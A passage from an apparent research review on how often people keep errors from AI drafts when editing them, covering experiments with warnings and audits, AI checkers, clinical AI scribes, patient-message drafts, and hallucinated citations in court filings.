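3. **Audit.** Afterwards, the writer or another person can see which passages of the finished text came from the AI, with new information in yellow and other changes in grey.

InkSync's warning means that a suggestion contains something the writer hadn't written, whether true or false. Detecting new information is a much easier task for GPT-4 than judging whether it is true, and its labels matched a human check for 97.5% of 200 suggestions. Accenture's orange marks covered only suspicious statements, so a false statement that looked sound would have no mark. InkSync's warning should appear whether or not a statement looks suspicious, but people then have to check many true statements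 as well.

#### How many false suggestions people accepted

The researchers asked 35 people to personalise a travel agency's emails to clients going to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia, destinations chosen because American participants were unlikely to know them well. The model switched between its normal instructions and instructions to insert subtle errors, so about half its suggestions were false. People had five minutes for each of two emails, one without warnings and one with warnings and suggested searches.

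| Average per email | Without help | With warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| True suggestions | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| False suggestions | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| False suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of false suggestions kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| Checks started | 0 | 2.1 |

The share of false suggestions that ended up in the email, which is roughly a retention rate, fell from 77% to 57%. Laban and colleagues say in their introduction that verification cut the number of accepted false suggestions by 44%, but that number fell from 2.3 to 1.7, a drop of 26%. The 44% is the share of false suggestions that people who had this help kept out.

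Even this improvement may not be entirely due to the warnings. The email with warnings apparently always came second, and by then some people may have noticed that the model was unreliable. When asked afterwards whether the model's information was accurate, participants gave an average answer of 3.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

A check took 44 seconds on average, so 2.1 checks would take about a minute and a half, or nearly a third of the session. Checking kept about 0.6 more false statements out of each email, which works out to roughly two and a half minutes per statement. With a better model, if one suggestion in 20 were false instead of one in two and people checked the same share of suggestions, keeping out one false statement would take about 25 minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the statement could do.

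#### Adding an audit

In a third task, people spent five minutes auditing an email written in one of the first two tasks. For emails written with warnings and searches, writers and auditors together kept out or flagged 73% of the false suggestions. If the writers kept out 43.5%, as in the table, the auditors flagged about half of the rest.

In practice, more than 27% of the errors could remain. The auditors could only flag false statements, which someone would then have to correct. The researchers also chose emails with at least five accepted suggestions, including both true and false ones, and told the auditors to verify everything the AI had written. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 20 emails may read the next one less closely.

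#### A comparison with manual editing

In an earlier experiment, Laban and colleagues had 52 people personalise similar emails using versions of InkSync without warnings or audits. This experiment included manual editing, and the errors in the AI's suggestions occurred naturally. Major factual errors appeared in 14.8% of emails from people who could ask the AI for content, compared with 6% of emails from people who had no AI or only its corrections of grammar and tone.

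People who could ask the AI for content included about five personalised recommendations per email on average, compared with about two in the other group. Both groups made roughly one major error per 35 recommendations, so the AI seems to have increased errors mainly by adding recommendations, not by making each one less reliable. This estimate is rough, since the 6% of emails with major errors in the other group amounts to only three or four emails.

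The two experiments show that warnings keep some false suggestions out of emails. Neither compares manual editing with AI editing that includes warnings, so they don't show that the resulting emails have as few errors as those written without AI.

### Showing doctors how confident the AI is

The research group whose earlier trial found that wrong recommendations misled doctors trained to use AI then designed a trial of a *nudge*, a change in how the advice appears that leaves doctors free to follow or reject it. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a plan to give 50 doctors ChatGPT's recommendations for six written cases, with errors planted in three, and to show the nudge to a random half of the doctors.

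The nudge has two parts. At the top of the panel, doctors see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. Each recommendation then has a colour based on how confident three language models are in it, on average:

- Red means that their confidence is lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is higher, but below 100%.
- Green means that all three are completely confident, and even then a standard safety warning remains.

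If ChatGPT is right on 85% of the test questions, a recommendation with an average confidence of 70% across the three models would be red, and one with 95% would be orange.

The registration predates enrollment, so it contains no results. The design can show whether the nudge improves diagnosis among doctors who receive AI advice. Like the first trial, it has no group working without the advice, and the doctors write their own answers instead of editing a draft.

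The colours can help only if the three models rate the wrong recommendations as doubtful. They may do this for planted errors but make the same natural errors as ChatGPT, especially since one of the three is OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A natural error would then be more likely to appear in orange or green, and doctors might trust it more than they would without colour. The researchers plan to compare the nudge's effect across colours, which should show whether those colours have this effect with planted errors. The three cases with correct recommendations also matter, because a nudge that makes doctors suspicious of everything could lead them to reject good advice.

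### Writing first and using AI afterwards

Lee, Yin and colleagues published an experiment in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, the 269 participants wrote without AI, copied what the AI had written, or wrote their own draft and then refined it with AI. The reported results, however, concern the participants' feelings.

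Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that the participants worked in human resources, communications and management, and that the tasks resembled their everyday writing. Those who copied AI text felt nearly 20% less ownership of it than people who wrote unaided, were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work without AI, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who wrote first and then used AI were about the same as those who had no AI.

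Everyone then did a second task without AI. The people who had copied in the first task still felt less confident and found the work less meaningful. They had enjoyed the first task more and been more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. After the second task, however, they were 21% less satisfied than people who had written without AI both times.

The experiment doesn't test whether people who feel more ownership of a text check it more carefully. Counting the errors in these texts wouldn't have answered that question either, because the researchers told the passive group to copy. A fair test would compare people who write first with people who edit an AI draft and are free to correct it.

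Other evidence on writing first is mixed. In the experiment with imaginary aliens, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation repeated fewer of its bad choices, particularly under time pressure. But the medical students who wrote a note before seeing the AI's version hardly improved it. Writing first also loses much of the time that a draft would save, as in the experiment with essays and stories.

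### A second AI as checker

Automated checkers can find many planted errors, but an editor still has to act on what they find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so using several different checkers can catch many more errors than using one. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

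Litvak didn't count false alarms, which waste editors' time. When DeepSeek-R1 checked ordinary radiology reports, more than 40% of its flags were false alarms. Combining the flags from several systems catches more errors but also includes the false alarms from each.

The benefit also depends on how often editors accept a correct flag. Suppose a checker flags 71% of the errors and editors fix 54% of those, the same as the share of omissions detected with orange and blue marks in Accenture's experiment. Editors would then correct only 38% of all the errors in response to flags, and they would have found some of those anyway.

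#### Deciding how much to check

Checking one well-chosen fact can be better than checking everything or nothing. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs that each had one wrong figure and varied how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. With a single lookup, it chose to check the figure containing the error about twice as often as it would have by chance.

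Lijo set the cost of a lookup at three minutes and that of a missed error at ten hours. With those prices and detection rates, the average cost per draft in minutes, including both lookups and missed errors, would be:

| Share of drafts with an error | No lookups | One | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| 5% | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 10% | 60 | 44 | 40 | 27 |

A single lookup is the best option when errors are rare, but checking everything is better when they are common. A doctor with little time could likewise check only the number of days against the prescription. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, because each detection rate comes from only 25 flawed drafts and a human editor might be better or worse at guessing which fact to check.

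#### Which errors a checker should look for

Clinicians already reject many drafts with obvious faults, so a checker that finds only those adds little. A checker would be more useful if it caught the subtle clinical errors that *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* found slightly more often in the drafts clinicians used. But the largest of these differences was only about one percentage point, or one or two of the 132 used drafts, which is weak evidence that clinicians are especially bad at spotting such errors.

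### Comparing like with like

The lower the retention rate, the more errors a draft can contain before editing it becomes worse than writing from scratch. InkSync's warnings and searches lowered *r* from 77% to 57%, which raises that limit by about a third if editors introduce no new errors. If someone also corrected everything the auditors flagged, *r* would fall to 27% and the limit would be nearly three times the original.

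But the audit took five minutes, as long as the editing, so a fair comparison would also give unassisted writers five more minutes or an auditor. Extra time can help them a great deal, as it did for the people who wrote essays about polluted water without a chatbot.

The extra time can also cancel out the time saved by using a draft. If full highlighting slowed Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT users by 43% to 61%, as it did Accenture's researchers, their average time would rise from 16 minutes to between 23 and 26, almost the 27 minutes that people took without ChatGPT. There would then be little reason to use a draft unless it improved the document.

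Some remedies would also work on text that a person writes alone. A checker that compares a reply with the patient's record can flag "ten days" whether the doctor typed it or left it in an AI draft. Giving the checker only to people who edit drafts would make editing look better than it is, because it would lower *r* but not *w*. To find out whether a clinic with such a checker should also use AI drafts, researchers would have to give the checker to both groups.

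## What drafting systems in daily use add to the picture

Experimenters decide how many drafts contain errors and usually require people to work from them, while in ordinary work nobody controls the errors and people can throw a draft away. Records from hospitals and courts help show whether the experimental results carry over to these conditions. They can't show whether editing leaves more errors than writing from scratch, because people chose when to use AI.

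### How often real drafts are wrong

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 18% of these omitted something, 11.5% contained hallucinations, and 9.3% had "accidental inclusions", details from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. About two thirds of the checked drafts had no fault. Nineteen (5.3%) had an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan.

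Experimenters plant serious errors much more often than drafting systems in daily use make them, but the overall error rates are closer. In the experiment on primary care doctors' messages, 22% of the drafts were flawed, compared with a third of UC Davis notes. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* reports that an automated checker found errors in 20% of 1,570 Stanford message drafts, although some of those "errors" were only a lack of empathy or a very short reply. But two of the experiment's 18 drafts (11%) mishandled a life-threatening emergency, twice the share of UC Davis notes with any serious error.

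The UC Davis figures are probably too low. The physicians judged drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and a doctor who would overlook an error when editing would probably overlook it when grading too. For omissions, the physicians reported whether the draft lacked anything they would have included when writing without AI. This comparison with unassisted writing is one-sided, because nobody counted what the draft included that the doctor would have forgotten.

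The error rate also depends heavily on how strict the review is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the 565 resulting notes. The models found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When the researchers varied the standard of review on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The match with the UC Davis figure may therefore be a coincidence.

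Fox and colleagues also cite one company's evaluation of its own AI scribe, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. If the AI notes were unedited and editing adds no hallucinations, doctors would have to remove all hallucinations from about a third of the flawed drafts to match the 20% rate.

There is no such baseline for serious errors. If doctors kept two thirds of them, as in the experiment on messages, 3.6% of signed UC Davis notes would contain one. If they kept 27%, which is probably the most that the CT readers left in, 1.4% of signed notes would contain one.

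### Clinicians skip most drafts

At NYU Langone Health, an AI system drafted replies to patients' messages, and staff could start from the draft or from a blank reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals over ten months. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) reports a similar average, 20%, for 162 clinicians at Stanford. The Dutch-speaking clinicians who started from the draft for 58% of messages seem unusual, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in most real-world pilots.

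Discarding a draft can be the best way to correct it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her physician discarded this and asked whether she could be pregnant. An experiment participant told to edit the draft might have improved the dietary advice without asking about pregnancy. Experiments that require participants to edit the draft therefore probably overstate how many errors remain in daily use.

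Low use also reduces any effect on errors across the clinic. If editing a draft adds an average of 0.1 errors to a reply, and clinicians edit drafts for 19.4% of replies, the average across all replies rises by about 0.02 errors.

Comparing the edited replies with the others in the logs would be misleading. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median of 331 seconds for replies that began with a draft and 355 for the rest, but staff may have chosen drafts for the easier messages. A hospital could avoid this problem by showing drafts for a random half of messages and counting the errors in all replies, including those where the clinician ignored the draft. But with drafts used a fifth of the time, a difference of 0.05 errors per edited reply would shrink to about 0.01 per reply, and the earlier figure of 2,760 documents per arm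 would rise to about 73,000 on the same assumptions. Experimenters can reasonably require people to use the draft instead, as long as they don't treat the result as the effect of offering one.

### Errors left in signed notes

The closest figure to a retention rate in ordinary work comes from older software. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes dictated by 144 physicians at two American health organizations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

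| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

*For the record* cites these same percentages for the benefit of human review, and the transcriptionists account for most of the drop in errors. The physicians' own review left in place up to 71% of the remaining errors and up to 51% of the clinically significant ones. The researchers compared totals instead of tracing each error, so the true rates are lower if the physicians introduced any errors. Sixteen signed notes still had the marks transcriptionists used for words they couldn't make out, which suggests that some physicians signed without reading.

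These physicians were checking their own words in real notes about their own patients, yet they left in perhaps half of the errors that mattered. That makes it harder to dismiss the high retention rates in experiments as a product of invented patients and low stakes. However, the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, and physicians may check less when a professional has already edited the text.

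Zhou and colleagues also mention two comparisons with typing. Their signed notes had 0.3 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.45 for typed notes in an earlier study of theirs. In an Australian study, clinicians using speech recognition without a transcriptionist produced documents with 4.3 times as many errors as typed ones. A second editor may explain the different results, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

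### Invented cases in court

Court decisions show that AI errors reach final documents. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), more than 1,300 in May 2026 (Smyth, *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

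The count doesn't give a retention rate, because nobody counts the filings that lawyers corrected before they reached a judge. If 800 filings by lawyers contained invented cases, they could be what remained of 1,000 flawed drafts, of which lawyers caught a fifth, or of 80,000, of which they caught 99%. The number of invented cases that courts missed is also unknown. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) found that 466 of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers don't name the AI tool.

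The database also doesn't show who checks worst. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these shares aren't error rates. Calculating error rates would require knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

The database does provide some evidence about the net error difference for invented court cases. A lawyer writing unaided would hardly ever invent a case, so the break-even retention rate for this kind of error is close to zero, as it was for the splint that nobody had applied. Nearly every invented case left in a brief is therefore an extra error, even if AI improves the brief in other ways.

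New cases appear to be declining. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Some of the decline may instead reflect delays in finding cases. The database has grown by about 1,620 since late December, but the four quarters account for only 1,390, so roughly 230 of the additions are presumably older decisions found later. Counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

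The database probably also misses most citations of real cases for points those cases don't support. Correcting the obvious part of an error can hide the rest. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

### How laboratory conditions change the retention rate

Some features of an experiment should make people keep fewer errors than they would at work, and others should make them keep more.

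| Feature of the experiment | Expected effect on retention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers watch or grade the work | Lower | People take more care when they expect someone to look |
| Errors are common | Lower | People who find one error look for others |
| People have a quiet session for the task | Lower | They face fewer interruptions and less of a backlog |
| Mistakes have no consequences | Higher | Nobody suffers if an error stays |
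| The case is invented or unfamiliar | Higher | The editor has no memory to compare the draft with |
| Nobody can ask the patient or client | Higher | Some doubts are impossible to settle |
| People can't discard the draft | Higher | They have to repair drafts they would normally reject |

The most important advantage of ordinary work over an experiment may be that the person editing the draft knows the case. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy. Someone who had been in the room would recognise these mistakes at once, but an experiment participant who has only the draft might not.

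Clinicians' edits to AI drafts are also more substantial than the superficial ones most professionals made in Noy and Zhang's experiment. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes at UC Irvine. They found that 40% of the edited passages involved changes to tests, procedures or orders, 27% involved changes to medication, and only 7% involved changes of tone or certainty. The study shows that clinicians correct facts, but it doesn't measure how many factual errors they leave. The researchers also chose only notes that someone had edited.

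A physician who saw the patient can notice when a note omits a symptom, but this advantage fades as the physician's memory of the visit does. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the median physician signed a note 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned it, which is long enough to forget an omitted symptom.

Workload, however, works against careful review. The UC Davis physicians had volunteered for the pilot and agreed to assess 20 drafts each, but despite repeated reminders they completed only 356 of the 620 assessments. If they lacked time for a short survey, they may also lack time to review drafts carefully. TechTarget reports a warning that employers who expect scribes to save time may give clinicians more work, which would leave less time for checking.

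Nobody has compared the sizes of these effects, so it isn't clear whether error retention is higher in the laboratory or at work. Knowing the patient and being watched should also reduce errors in unassisted writing, but the share of flawed drafts and the freedom to discard them affect only editing. An experiment with unrealistic values for those two is therefore especially likely to misestimate the net difference in errors.

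### What a system would have to log

To calculate a retention rate from ordinary work, a hospital would need to keep:

- every draft as the clinician first saw it, including discarded ones, with the version of the AI model
- the final text, and the changes in between
- the evidence available at the time, such as the recording of the visit and the patient's record
- a list of the errors in each draft, made by someone who doesn't know what the clinician changed
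- a check of the final text by the same standard, which separates retained from introduced errors

Some hospitals already store much of this, but the lists of errors are missing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) draws on the drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections at UC Irvine, where the system also transcribed the visits. Researchers at Stanford extracted 146,681 patient messages, each with its draft and the clinician's reply.

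Making those lists requires human reviewers. Estimating the retention rate to within about 10 percentage points would take 100 drafts with a serious error. If 5.3% of drafts contain one, reviewers would have to check about 1,900 drafts, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. Software could do some of the work, but in a test on 100 Stanford messages, the better of two automated checkers found errors in 36, while a physician found them in 57.

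How strictly reviewers judge errors affects the retention rate less than it affects error prevalence, because they apply the same standard to the draft and the final text. A reviewer who counts only blatant errors will still find a lower retention rate, since editors are most likely to remove those errors.

Recordings help less with omissions. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined the facts missing from AI drafts for 3,000 primary care visits. Only 14.9% of these facts were in the transcript but left out by the AI. Others were missing because, for example, the doctor had seen something without saying it aloud, or the software had transcribed speech incorrectly. A reviewer with only the transcript would miss many of these, so the hospital would also have to ask the doctor soon after the visit.

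Edit rates are much easier to log than errors, but they are a poor substitute for error counts. UC Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a note, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Nurses in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* revised between 51% and 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, month and shift. Neither figure measures whether the edits fixed errors. Edit rates are conclusive only for drafts that nobody changed, because any errors in them remain. These drafts made up 14.9% of the UC Davis notes with editing data.

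To compare editing with writing, the hospital would also have to check notes that clinicians wrote unaided, and randomly choose which visits get a draft. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, also want researchers to follow errors after the note is signed, into referrals, orders and later notes. A wrong dose in one signed note is a single retained error, but other clinicians may copy it into the next medication list.
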